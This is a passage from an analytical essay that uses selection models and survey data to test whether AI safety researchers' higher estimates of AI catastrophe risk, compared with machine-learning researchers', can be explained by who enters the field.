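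Real employers are probably somewhere in between. They care a lot about skill, but many also want evidence that an applicant shares the organisation's mission, such as a completed fellowship. Commitment matters more for some jobs than others. Organisations often hire finance and legal staff from outside the AI safety community, but they usually want programme managers who already know the field. For senior operations jobs, they complain that they struggle to find people with both experience and commitment. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% would have trouble showing commitment to reducing it, so hiring adds some selection on belief to any that occurred when people decided whether to apply.

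### Worried people who did not enter

Many worried researchers remain in mainstream machine learning, so worry alone is not enough to make people enter AI safety. In 2022, 9% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least an even chance. If the same share of the 21,800 authors held that view, they numbered about 2,000, compared with about 400 people in the whole safety field that year.

A fairer comparison is with authors whose estimates are at least 25%, the median at the 2026 summit. Grace and colleagues do not report this share for 2023, but their other figures allow an estimate. On the general version of the extinction question, the mean was 16%, and 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. At least half gave 5% or less, so respondents below 10% contributed at most about 3 percentage points to the mean. The other 47% therefore averaged at least 28%.

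If people in this group who answered below 25% averaged 12%, and those who answered 25% or above averaged 60%, then about a third of the group, or 16% of all respondents, answered 25% or above. The same assumptions give about 7% for the overall-impact question, which had a much lower mean. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can replace these estimates with an exact count.

If the respondents were typical, between 1,500 and 3,500 of the 21,800 authors had estimates of at least 25%. Even if all 600 people doing technical safety work in 2025 were among them, at least 900 of these authors would be working on something else. At most 39% of them would have entered safety work if the lower figure is right, and at most 17% if the higher one is. The true shares are probably smaller, because some safety workers do not publish at these venues and some have estimates below 25%.

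Non-response could make these numbers too high. If the people who ignored the survey were half as likely as respondents to give an estimate of 25% or above, the range would be about 900 to 2,000 authors. That is still larger than the technical safety field, so high concern alone is not enough to bring a researcher into it.

However, most of these authors may not be worried enough to change jobs. Karanam reports that in the survey that used open questions, only 3% of researchers said they were most worried about advanced AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 9% who named misinformation. Three per cent of 21,800 is about 650, close to the number of technical safety workers, so it is possible that many people whose main worry is extinction do enter the field. The 3% figure alone can't show this, because nobody has checked how many of those researchers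 already work in AI safety.

Researchers can also take the risk seriously without thinking they should work on it. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 58% of respondents said that the difficulty of giving a very capable AI the right goals was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But only 27% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it less valuable. The 2023 survey found the same pattern. It also found that 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but respondents can want more safety research without wanting to do it themselves.

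Extreme pessimism can also keep people out of AI safety. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) pointed out that someone who is nearly certain of a very bad outcome may think the situation is hopeless and see little point in safety research. If this is common, people with the highest estimates could be less likely to enter the field than people at 30% or 40%. People also have ordinary reasons to stay where they are, such as a good salary, a half-finished doctorate or a family that does not want to move to San Francisco.

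### The range to use

The models below use entry rates of 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The 0.1% rate applies if nearly every AI developer in the world is a possible recruit. That assumption is hard to defend, but it shows how much selection could explain in the most favourable case. A rate of about 1% fits a pool of developers who know the arguments. The 5% rate comes from comparing the size of the 2025 safety field with the number of conference authors, and it would rise to 10% if the field were twice as large as counted. The 10% rate also applies if about a tenth of the pool would like to do safety work and employers choose among them for reasons unrelated to belief. The most relevant rates are 1% to 5%, because the surveys compare safety researchers with machine-learning authors.

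## Can a sharp cut-off on belief reproduce the gap?

Suppose that everyone whose catastrophe estimate is above some fixed level goes into AI safety, and nobody else does. This sharp cut-off model is too simple, since people also choose jobs for the salary, location and colleagues, but it is a good starting point because it is the strongest possible selection on belief. If a field has room for 1% of the pool, taking the most worried 1% gives the recruits the highest possible median estimate. So if a sharp cut-off produced too small a gap, selection alone could not be the explanation.

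In fact the model has the opposite problem. With realistic numbers, it produces a gap that is much too large.

### The formula

We assume that the pool's estimates, expressed in log-odds, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with median μ and standard deviation σ, which measures their spread. If the typical person says 5%, μ is −2.94.

If 1,000 people are ranked from most to least worried and only the top 1% enter, there are ten entrants. Five of them, or 0.5% of the whole pool, are above the entrants' median. In general, if a share q of the pool enters, a share q/2 is above the entrants' median and a share 1 − q/2 is below it.

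The remaining step is to find how far up the bell curve that point is. Statisticians write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its middle. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, starts from the share and gives the number of standard deviations. For example, 99.5% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.58 standard deviations above the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.995) = 2.58. This gives

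entrants' median = μ + σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − q/2)

In words, start at the pool's median and go up by a number of spreads that depends only on the entry rate.

The gap is the entrants' median minus the median of everyone else. Removing the few people with the highest estimates barely changes the median of those who remain. With a spread of 2, for example, removing the top 1% lowers it from 5% to 4.9%. The remaining group's median therefore stays close to μ, so μ cancels out and the gap is very nearly σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − q/2). The gap would be the same size whether the typical machine-learning researcher said 1% or 20%.

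| Entry rate (q) | Entrants' median, in spreads above the pool's median |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.29 |
| 1% | 2.58 |
| 5% | 1.96 |
| 10% | 1.64 |

Doubling the spread doubles the gap, and making the entry rate a hundred times smaller has the same effect. The entry rate is very uncertain, but the gap is much less sensitive to it than to the spread.

### How spread out are machine-learning researchers' estimates?

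A spread of 1 means that about two thirds of people have odds within a factor of 2.7 of the median. With a median of 5%, that range is 1.9% to 12.5%. A spread of 2 raises the factor to 7.4 and widens the range to 0.7% to 28%.

σ can't be measured by converting every survey answer to log-odds and taking the standard deviation, because many people answer 0%, which has no log-odds. In the 2022 survey, AI Impacts found that a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%. Replacing the zeros with some small number makes the result depend on the number chosen. Suppose a quarter of people say 0% and the rest centre on 10% with a standard deviation of 1.2 in log-odds. Replacing each zero with one in a thousand gives the whole group a standard deviation of 2.3, while using one in a million gives 5.1.

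Using the mean avoids this problem. A few very high estimates pull the mean above the median, and a wider spread increases the difference. The zeros hardly affect the mean, because changing a quarter of all answers from 0% to 0.1% would raise it by only 0.025 percentage points.

The mean can be computed numerically from the spread, σ, though no simple formula links them. With a median of 5%, the mean is 8.8% when σ is 1.3, 13.4% when σ is 2 and 16.1% when σ is 2.4. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the mean for each question, and these means imply quite different values of σ. The shares of people who gave very high answers, which Grace and colleagues report for 2023 and AI Impacts for 2022, also imply quite different values.

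| Question and statistic | Implied spread (σ) |
|---|---|
| Overall impact, 2023: mean of 9% | 1.3 |
| Overall impact, 2023: 10% of people at 25% or more | 1.4 |
| Overall impact, 2022: mean of 14% | 2.1 |
| Overall impact, 2022: 9% of people at 50% or more | 2.2 |
| Loss-of-control version, 2023: mean of 19.4%, median of 10% | 1.9 |
| 100-year version, 2023: mean of 14.4% | 2.1 |
| General version, 2023: mean of 16.2% | 2.4 |

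The low figures all come from the overall-impact question in 2023. Researchers' real opinions are unlikely to have converged that much in little more than a year, particularly as the mean on the general version hardly moved (15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023). The format of the overall-impact question probably held its high answers down. The general version is closer to the question the summit attendees answered, so its spread is more relevant.

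Two other statistics for the general version support a spread of about 2.4. Grace and colleagues report that the raw percentages had a standard deviation of 23 points, and a bell curve with σ = 2.4 also gives 23. They also report that the middle half of the answers covered a range of 19 points. Since the median was 5% and people tend to give round numbers, the quartiles were almost certainly 1% and 20%. The same curve gives 1% and 21%.

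The lower quartile is less trustworthy than this agreement suggests. On the 100-year version, the middle half of answers covered 19.9 points, which suggests quartiles of 0.1% and 20%. Those quartiles imply a spread of 4.1. This differs from the spread on the other version only because the person a quarter of the way up the list wrote 0.1% instead of 1%, and few people have thought hard enough about the risk to tell the two apart. The upper half matters most here, because the sharp cut-off model takes everyone from the top of the list. The distance from the median to the upper quartile implies a spread of 2.3 on both versions.

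Rounding also distorts the upper half of the answers. On the general version, 47% of people gave 10% or more. A bell curve with a median of 5% would need an implausibly large spread of about 10 to put 47% of people above 10%. People whose real opinion is 6% or 8% are probably writing down 5% or 10%. The underlying median may then be nearer 7%, in which case a mean of 16.2% implies a spread of about 2.0 instead of 2.4.

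A spread of 2 therefore seems the best single guess, with 1.3 and 2.4 as the low and high cases.

### What the model predicts

With these spreads and a pool median of 5%, the formula gives the following medians for safety researchers:

| Entry rate | σ = 1.3 | σ = 2 | σ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79% | 97% | 99% |
| 1% | 60% | 90% | 96% |
| 5% | 40% | 73% | 85% |
| 10% | 31% | 59% | 73% |

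The median at the 2026 summit was 25%, lower than every number in the table. At an entry rate of 1% and a spread of 2, the typical safety researcher would be 90% sure of catastrophe, but only a small minority of the field is that sure. The predicted gap is 5.15 in log-odds, nearly three times the observed 1.85.

The bottom-left corner, which uses the overall-impact question and assumes that a tenth of the pool enters, gives 31%. That is fairly close to the summit's 25% and closer to the 30% in Bensinger's survey. So the median alone does not quite rule out the model, although both assumptions are at the edge of what the evidence allows.

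The survey answers also imply high estimates without assuming a bell curve. This matters because, at an entry rate of 1%, the formula relies on the top 0.5% of the pool, where real opinions may not follow a bell curve. In 2022, 9% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more. If the most worried 5% had all gone into safety, they would all have had estimates of at least 50%. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply to the survey, the true share would be about 4.5%, and at an entry rate of 1% everyone entering safety would still have had an estimate that high.

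The model has the same problem even with the 2023 overall-impact answers, which are the most favourable to it. One in ten respondents gave 25% or more. If only the 5% of respondents with the highest estimates entered the field, nobody in it would be below 25%, but half of the summit attendees gave 25% or less.

### Choosing the spread to fit

A defender of the model could reply that survey-based estimates of σ are rough, and solve instead for the spread that would reproduce the gap. For each entry rate, this is the gap of 1.85 divided by the number of spreads. Each fitted value also implies further predictions, which are easy to compare with the surveys.

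| Entry rate | Spread needed | Lowest estimate among entrants | Middle half of entrants | Machine-learning researchers at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.56 | 23% | 24% to 27% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.72 | 22% | 23% to 28% | 15% |
| 5% | 0.94 | 20% | 22% to 30% | 21% |
| 10% | 1.12 | 18% | 21% to 32% | 25% |
| Surveys | 1.3 to 2.4 | 5% | 14% to 50% | 38% to 51% |

If 1% of the pool enters, the model matches the median of 25% by construction, but its estimates are too close together. No safety researcher in the model has an estimate below 22%, half are between 23% and 28%, and only one in a hundred is above 43%. At the summit, a quarter of the attendees (about 15 people) gave 14% or less, and another quarter gave 50% or more. In log-odds, the middle half of the real estimates covers a range almost seven times as wide as in the model.

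Some of those 15 people may have entered with higher estimates and become less worried since. That would help explain the low estimates that the model doesn't produce, but the model also gets the machine-learning researchers' estimates wrong. With a spread of 0.72, half of them would be between 3% and 8%, and only 15% would say 10% or more. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% gave estimates of 10% or more, depending on the question. Rounding explains part of this difference, but even if everybody between 7.5% and 10% rounded up to 10%, the model's figure would rise only to 27%.

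The model fits the sceptics even worse. It implies that about one researcher in 2,000 has an estimate below 0.5%, but a quarter of respondents in 2022 answered 0%. Some of those zeros may be careless answers, but nearly all of them would have to be for the model to be right.

Higher entry rates help a little. At a 10% entry rate, the model requires a spread of 1.12, not far below the lowest survey estimate. With generous rounding, it would put about 35% of machine-learning researchers at 10% or more, close to the 38% on the overall-impact question. But it would still put every safety researcher at 18% or more. Any model with a sharp cut-off has this weakness, because it sets a minimum estimate for entry, and that minimum can be low only if many people enter.

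The true gap may well be smaller than 1.85, which would make the fit worse. With an entry rate of 1%, a gap of 1.1 would require a spread of only 0.43, which would make machine-learning researchers nearly unanimous.

### Choosing the entry rate to fit

One can also keep the realistic spread of 2 and ask what entry rate would give a median of 25%. The answer is 36%.

This version fits well in most respects. The cut-off falls at 10%, and the middle half of safety researchers' estimates lies between 15% and 44%, compared with 14% to 50% at the summit. About 35% of machine-learning researchers would say 10% or more, only slightly below the lowest survey figure. But the model would need 36% of the 21,800 authors at the six venues to enter AI safety. That is about 7,800 people, seven times the 1,100 who worked in the field in 2025. The share needed would be 44% with a spread of 2.4 and 16% with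 a spread of 1.3.

So safety researchers' estimates look roughly like those of the most worried third of machine-learning researchers, but the safety field is far too small to contain that third. Most of the people worried enough to pass the cut-off must be doing something other than safety work.

### Could survey error rescue the cut-off?

The model could also be defended if people's survey answers poorly reflect the considered opinions that guide their careers. Those opinions could have a spread of 0.72 and a sharp cut-off at 22%, while hasty answers make each group look more divided than it is. For example, a safety researcher whose considered estimate is 25% might write 10% on a busy day.

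Survey answers no doubt contain errors, but the errors would have to be huge. To turn a real spread of 0.72 into a measured spread of 2, they would have to account for 87% of the variance in machine-learning researchers' answers. Errors of the same size would give the safety researchers' answers a spread of about 1.9, but the summit quartiles imply only about 1.3. This comparison is not conclusive, because safety researchers think about the question for a living and may well answer more carefully. But errors this large would also remove most of the model's appeal. A person's stated estimate would be only loosely related to the opinion that drives their choice of career, so there would be no sharp cut-off in the survey answers used to measure the gap.

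### Too much selection

The cut-off model fails because it selects too strongly. Machine-learning researchers disagree so much, and so few people work in safety, that a sharp cut-off would produce a gap of about 5, while the real gap is 1.85. This supports the claim that selection could produce a gap as large as the real one, so the gap's size alone is no reason to assume that safety researchers learned something or talked one another into pessimism.

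A model that can generate any gap from 0 to 5 does not show that selection produced the observed gap of 1.85, because selection could explain all of that gap or only a small part of it. The failure of the sharp cut-off does show that a realistic model has to let many worried people stay out of the field and some much less worried people join it.

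## Can a weaker link between belief and entry reproduce it?

In a more realistic model, belief is only one of the reasons people enter AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who announced a move into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal. Tsimerman was very worried that AI could kill everyone, but he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Gowers, also a mathematician, then joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new safety institute, though he was less worried than Tsimerman.

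The partial selection model allows for people like these. Everyone in the pool has some inclination to enter safety work, which combines their catastrophe estimate with their skills, salary, friends, values and location. The share q of the pool with the strongest inclination enters. The belief–entry correlation, ρ, measures how closely estimates and inclination go together. If ρ is 1, the most worried people are the most inclined to enter, so the model reduces to the sharp cut-off. If ρ is 0, belief is unrelated to entry, and the recruits' estimates look like a random sample of the pool's.

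Economists have long used the same mathematics to study pay. *Heckman selection-t model* (Lachos Davila, Prates and Dey, 2020) traces it to James Heckman's work in the 1970s on women's wages. Heckman could observe wages only for women who had jobs, and those women were not a random sample of all women.

### The entrants' average and spread

Suppose that estimates (in log-odds) and inclination both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ. Greene, in *Limited Dependent Variables*, gives formulas for the average and variance of one quantity among people who are above a cut-off on the other. In this case they are

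entrants' mean = μ + ρσλ

entrants' variance = σ²[1 − ρ²λ(λ − z)]

Here z = Φ⁻¹(1 − q) is the cut-off on inclination, in standard deviations above the pool's average. The entrants' average inclination, in the same units, is λ = φ(z)/q, where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

| Entry rate (q) | Cut-off (z) | Entrants' average inclination (λ) | λ(λ − z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 0.93 |
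| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0.83 |

At an entry rate of 1%, the average entrant is 2.67 standard deviations more inclined to do safety work than the average member of the pool. Part of that difference comes from skills, friends and other factors besides belief. If the correlation between belief and inclination is 0.5, entrants' estimates are on average 1.33 standard deviations above the pool's.

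The last column is the fraction of the variance in inclination that disappears when only the top of the pool enters. It is close to 1 because people who pass a high cut-off have similar inclinations. Animal breeders use the same quantity to calculate how much variation remains among the animals they keep. *Response to genomic selection* (Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma, 2012) gives 0.86 for a herd in which the best 5% become parents, which matches the table.

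Entrants' estimates lose much less of their variance with a weaker link than under the sharp cut-off, because the loss is multiplied by ρ², the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 and an entry rate of 1%, entrants keep 77% of the pool's variance in estimates. Under the sharp cut-off they keep only 10%, which is why that model predicted near-unanimity among safety researchers.

The formula gives a mean and the summit figure is a median, but in the cases below the mean and median differ by at most about 0.01 in log-odds.

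### Fitting the summit's answers

The model now has to match both the median answer of attendees at the 2026 summit, which was 25%, and the spread of their answers. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, or from −1.82 to 0 in log-odds. The middle half of a bell curve is about 1.35 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of the attendees' answers was 1.82/1.35, which by coincidence is also about 1.35.

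Take an entry rate of 1% and a pool median of 5%. The conference surveys did not exclude safety researchers, so 5% can stand for the whole pool. The gap of 1.85 must equal ρσλ, and λ is 2.67, so

ρσ = 1.85/2.67 = 0.69

Rearranging the variance formula gives the pool's variance as the entrants' variance plus whatever selection removed:

σ² = 1.35² + 0.69² × 0.90 = 1.82 + 0.43 = 2.25

The pool's spread is therefore 1.50, and the correlation is 0.69/1.50, or 0.46. The same steps give the other rows of the next table. Its last three columns show, for each correlation, the chance that someone with a given estimate enters the field.

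| Entry rate | Spread (σ) | Correlation (ρ) | Chance of entry at 5% | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.45 | 0.38 | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1.50 | 0.46 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 1.58 | 0.57 | 2.3% | 12% | 24% |
| 10% | 1.65 | 0.64 | 4.8% | 23% | 42% |

All four spreads lie within the 1.3 to 2.4 range found among machine-learning researchers. This is a big improvement on the sharp cut-off, which needed a spread of 0.72 at an entry rate of 1%. The model also puts 10% to 13% of the pool at 25% or above, consistent with the 7% to 16% estimated earlier from the survey answers.

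The fit is imperfect because the fitted spreads are all well below 2, the best single estimate for machine-learning researchers. With a spread of 1.50, only 2.5% of the pool would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or higher, whereas 9% of respondents did so in 2022. If the spread is 2 and the entry rate is 1%, a correlation of 0.35 reproduces the median of 25%, but the middle half of safety researchers' estimates would run from 9% to 54%, a wider range than at the summit.

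The model also gets the summit's extremes slightly wrong. A bell curve with a median of 25% and a spread of 1.35 would put about five of the 59 attendees below 5% and about four at 70% or above, but nobody was below 5% and nine were at 70% or above. Rounding explains some of this, since a person who thinks 4% may well write 5%. The guest list may explain more, because the organisers of a meeting on existential risk have little reason to invite someone who considers the risk tiny. If so, the field has more sceptics than the summit did and a wider spread of opinion, which would bring the fitted σ closer to 2.

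A smaller gap is easier to produce. With an entry rate of 1% and a gap of 1.1, the fit needs a spread of 1.40 and a correlation of only 0.29.

### Are these correlations plausible?

A correlation of 0.46 between belief and inclination to enter safety work is fairly modest. In about 65% of randomly chosen pairs from the pool, the person with the higher catastrophe estimate would also be more inclined to enter, compared with 50% if belief made no difference. Variation in belief would account for about 21% of the variation in inclination.

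The table of entry chances also shows this. In every row, a person who puts the risk at 25% is about five or six times as likely to enter the field as a person who puts it at 5%. That ratio is easy to believe for a field whose purpose is to reduce the risk. At an entry rate of 1%, nearly 95% of people who put the risk at 50% still work in other fields.

No one seems to have measured ρ directly. Doing so would require asking students for their estimates before they chose a career, then waiting to see who entered the field. At an entry rate of 1%, a study would have to follow about 5,000 students to end up with 50 safety researchers. Most of the indirect evidence suggests that belief affects entry but is far from decisive.

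In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, presenting arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asking for their reactions. Most came from a random sample of people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. Of the 55 who discussed whether they would work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), 13 were potentially interested. Gates was less likely to raise the question with people who had rejected the arguments, so 13 out of 55 overstates the share among all 97. Even if none of the other 42 were interested, the share would be 13%, about seven times the 1.8% entry rate estimated earlier for conference authors in 2022.

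Saying "I might be interested" to an interviewer commits a researcher to nothing. But if the true level of interest is even a third of what interviewees reported, most interested researchers do not enter, and something other than belief keeps them out. Some interviewees also had reasons to doubt that alignment was the right thing to work on. Seventeen said they were more concerned about people misusing AI, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates tried to predict which researchers were likely to become interested, but found the process messy and gave up on publishing the working.

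People at the leading AI companies also worry without changing jobs. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories slightly outnumbered the safety field as counted in 2025. Some of them do work on safety, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could sign. Still, many of them evidently see a serious danger and continue to build the technology.

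Gowers mentions that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This argument could weaken the correlation, because someone who accepts it has a reason to work on safety whether they put the total risk at 2% or 40%, provided they think the work could achieve that much. Employers who hire mainly for skill also weaken the correlation.

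Other things strengthen the link between belief and entry without belief directly affecting career choice. Someone with friends in AI safety hears more of the arguments and also more about job openings. Tsimerman's two reasons may have had a common cause, since rapid progress in AI could make a mathematician both more worried about the technology and less hopeful about a career in mathematics.

Career preferences can also influence risk estimates. Gowers admits that he resisted thinking about extinction risk, partly because he feared that a high estimate would bring unwelcome moral responsibilities. A researcher who doesn't want to change careers may avoid the arguments for the same reason, and so keep a low estimate. The formula only requires that people with high estimates be more inclined to enter, so all of these effects count towards ρ.

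Correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 therefore seem plausible. The 0.64 needed at an entry rate of 10% is harder to accept, because it implies that 42% of people who put the chance of catastrophe at 50% become safety researchers. That might be true of people who apply for safety fellowships, but is much too high for conference authors, since far more of them held such views in 2022 than there were people working in the whole safety field.

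### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Matching two facts is easy with two adjustable numbers, since almost any median and spread for the safety researchers would have produced some solution for ρ and σ. The result is informative because the solutions turned out to be realistic, which they might not have been. So selection alone could explain the difference, but other explanations fit just as well.

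To see how well a weaker link can reproduce the gap, we add an entry effect (τ), the change in a person's estimate caused by studying the arguments or working in the field. For simplicity, we assume this effect is the same for everyone in log-odds, and we keep the entry rate at 1%.

| Gap due to selection | Correlation (ρ) | Pool's spread (σ) | Entry effect (τ) | Safety median | Safety spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
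| All of it | 0.46 | 1.50 | 0 | 25% | 1.35 |
| Half of it | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 25% | 1.35 |
| None of it | 0 | 1.35 | 1.85 | 25% | 1.35 |

The rows give the same results for safety researchers. They differ in the pool's spread, but only between 1.35 and 1.50, and the surveys of machine-learning researchers narrow that spread only to between 1.3 and 2.4. This is an identification problem, meaning that different values of the unknowns lead to the same observations. Surveying 5,000 safety researchers instead of 59 would therefore not show which row is correct.

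In practice, the shape of the distribution of safety researchers' answers provides no further usable evidence. Arnold, Beaver and colleagues showed that people selected in this way have a distribution related to the "skew-normal", a bell curve that leans to one side by an amount that depends on how strong the selection was. With the correlations fitted here, the lean is almost zero in the model.

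The summit's answers are skewed upwards. In log-odds, the upper quartile was 1.10 above the median and the lower quartile 0.72 below it, while in the model both are about 0.91 from the median. But a sample of 59 people from a symmetrical population would show at least this much asymmetry about a quarter of the time, and attendees' tendency to answer 25% or 50% exaggerates the skew.

Economists have struggled with the same problem even with much better data. Greene analyses a sample of 753 married women, 428 of whom did paid work, using data on each woman's education, experience and family. One standard method gave a correlation of −0.34 between the unobserved influences on wages and on taking a job. Another gave −0.13, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero.

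Unlike those wage data, the AI surveys cover people who did not enter as well as people who did. But nobody knows what the safety researchers believed before they joined, which is a serious disadvantage.

One way to separate selection from an effect of entry is to find something that makes entering the field easier or harder but does not otherwise affect beliefs. Economists call the second condition an exclusion restriction. Citizenship might work, because some government jobs in AI policy are open only to citizens. Suppose that two groups hold the same range of opinions, but rules about who may apply mean that 2% of the first group enters and only 0.2% of the second. If selection explains the whole gap and ρσ is 0.69 in both groups, entrants should have a median of 22% in the first group and 32% in the second, because overcoming the bigger obstacle takes stronger motivation, and worry is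 part of that motivation. If the gap comes entirely from an effect of entry that is the same size in both groups, both medians should be 25%.

About 85 respondents from each group would be enough to detect that difference fairly reliably. A rougher test would be to ask safety researchers in a survey how much pay they gave up. If selection on belief is strong, those who gave up the most should have the highest estimates. But people who have given up a lot of money for a cause may also convince themselves that it was worth it, which could produce the same pattern.

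### Fatter tails and other pools

The results so far assume bell curves, but the entrants come from far out on the curve for inclination, where that assumption is hardest to check. The usual alternative is Student's t distribution, which has a similar shape but fatter tails. With five degrees of freedom (the setting that controls how fat the tails are), about 1 person in 33 is more than three units from the middle, compared with 1 in 370 on a bell curve.

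Simulations by Lachos Davila and colleagues showed that models based on bell curves can produce poor results when the data have fat tails. Ding (2014), in *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models*, re-examined three data sets that other researchers had analysed. All three showed signs of fat tails, and whether selection appeared to be present depended heavily on the type of curve assumed.

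Fat tails make a big difference here too. If estimates and inclination jointly follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the entrants' median rises from 25% to 49%. This keeps the entry rate at 1% and the pool's median at 5%, with the same curve width (1.50) and correlation (0.46) as in the fit. With these tails, a correlation of 0.29 is enough to produce a median of 25%.

However, the entrants in this version of the model disagree too much to match the summit estimates. The middle half of their estimates would run from 4% to 73%, compared with 14% to 50% at the summit. In this version, people with an extremely strong or weak inclination to do safety work also tend to have extreme beliefs about catastrophe, in either direction. The entrants have an extremely strong inclination, so they include more extreme pessimists and more extreme sceptics than before.

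Adjusting both numbers to match the summit requires a correlation of about 0.58 and a much narrower pool, in which half of machine-learning researchers give estimates between 3% and 8% and only 18% give 10% or more. The surveys rule that out, since between 38% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. So the good joint fit depends on the tails being fairly thin, or at least on extreme belief and extreme inclination not tending to occur in the same people. Nobody has the data to check this, because it concerns only a few people in every hundred and no survey has measured inclination.

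The correlation needed also depends on the choice of pool. Many recruits come from student groups, philosophy, mathematics and policy rather than machine learning. Suppose the relevant pool is people already interested in reducing large risks, with a median estimate of 10%. The gap between safety researchers and their own pool is then only 1.10, and the other 0.75 of the headline gap is there because machine-learning researchers are a different population. At an entry rate of 5%, a correlation of 0.37 and a spread of 1.43 would produce the 1.10 gap.

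But people may well have joined that pool because they were worried. A model that starts from the pool leaves out this earlier selection, which makes the correlation look weaker than it would over the whole path from school to safety job.

A less worried pool has the opposite effect. If recruits came from software developers with a median estimate of 2%, a fit would need a correlation of 0.63 with an entry rate of 1%. With an entry rate of 0.1%, which is more realistic for such a large pool, it would need 0.53.

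### Has growth diluted the field?

The model makes one prediction that does not depend on the summit alone. As a field takes in a larger share of its pool, it has to recruit people who are less inclined to join, and they should be less worried on average. If ρσ stays at 0.69 and the pool's median stays at 5%, raising the entry rate from 0.1% to 1% should lower the safety researchers' median from 35% to 25%. If the effects of entering the field explained the whole gap, growth would not change the median.

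The early record seems to contradict this. In July 2008, when hardly anybody worked on AI safety, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom handed out a questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), gives a median of 5% for the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The 2026 summit's median was 25%, so concern appears to have risen while the field grew.

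But the people at the Oxford conference were not AI safety researchers. They answered questions about nuclear war, pandemics and nanotechnology as well as AI, and most were probably not mainly interested in AI. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the true median could have been lower than 5%. The summit's 25% covers extinction from all causes plus permanent disempowerment. The closest 2008 figure is the 19% median for extinction from all causes, only 0.35 lower in log-odds.

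Comparing a 2017 prediction with a 2021 survey gives some support to dilution. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger recalls predicting in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than a 10% chance on a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by unsolved technical problems. In the 2021 survey, 11 of the 19 comparable respondents (58%) answered a similar question with a probability above 10%. Bensinger thought the difference at least partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but acknowledged that the original prediction may have been wrong.

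Dilution alone could hardly have caused such a large drop. In the fitted model, a fall from 80% to 58% would require the entry rate to rise roughly twentyfold in four years, from just under 1% to about 17%. The field grew far more slowly than that. Comparing a guess with the answers of 19 people also provides very weak evidence.

The comparison between 2021 and 2026 is better, since both surveys covered people working on long-term risks. The field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to about 1,400 in 2026. If the pool had stayed the same size and the entry rate had reached 1% by 2026, the model would predict a fall in the median from about 31% to 25%. Bensinger's 2021 question about unintended AI behaviour had a median of 30%, close to the model's starting figure. But his question about too little safety research had a median of 20%, which would mean a rise to the summit's 25%. Neither question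 matches the summit's wording, so there is no good reason to prefer the one that fits the model.

The predicted change is also too small for these surveys to detect. It is 0.28 in log-odds, while the survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett and the one by Bensinger differed by 1.35. Even with identical wording and random sampling, detecting a change of 0.28 fairly reliably would take roughly 300 respondents per survey, which was three quarters of the field in 2022.

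The entry rate may have risen little, if at all. The AI safety field grew about 37-fold between 2015 and 2025, but if the number of machine-learning researchers doubled every two years, as the number of papers may have done, it grew 32-fold over the same decade. The entry rate would then have risen by only about 15%, and the model would predict almost no change in the median.

Meanwhile, AI systems made large advances within a single year in working independently, hacking and speeding up AI research, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes. Evidence that multiplied the odds everyone gives to catastrophe by 1.6 would completely hide the effect of a tenfold rise in the entry rate. *Pacing the Frontier* and the survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported suggest that the pool's opinions are moving.

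A better test would track the gap between the two professions' estimates instead of the safety researchers' median. News that raises everyone's log-odds by the same amount leaves the gap in log-odds unchanged, while a rising entry rate should shrink it. This requires both groups to answer the same question every few years. Machine-learning authors have done so since 2016, but there does not seem to be a matching series for safety researchers.

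## How much of the spread in estimates is noise?

The entry models use only the total spread of opinion in the pool, about 2 in log-odds. They would produce the same gap whether that spread came from information, as with the inspection report on the dam, or from error, as with the nervous volunteers. The weight that the safety researchers' 25% deserves depends on how much of the spread comes from each.

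### Why two people give different numbers

Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 25%. The more worried one may have seen test results that the other hasn't. One of them may have made a mistake, such as counting the same argument twice or giving too much weight to a vivid story. Or they may expect the same future but define catastrophe differently, with only one of them including a world in which people live comfortably but no longer control anything.

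The spread therefore comes from information, meaning and noise. If these are unrelated to one another, their variances add up to the total:

σ² = information + meaning + noise

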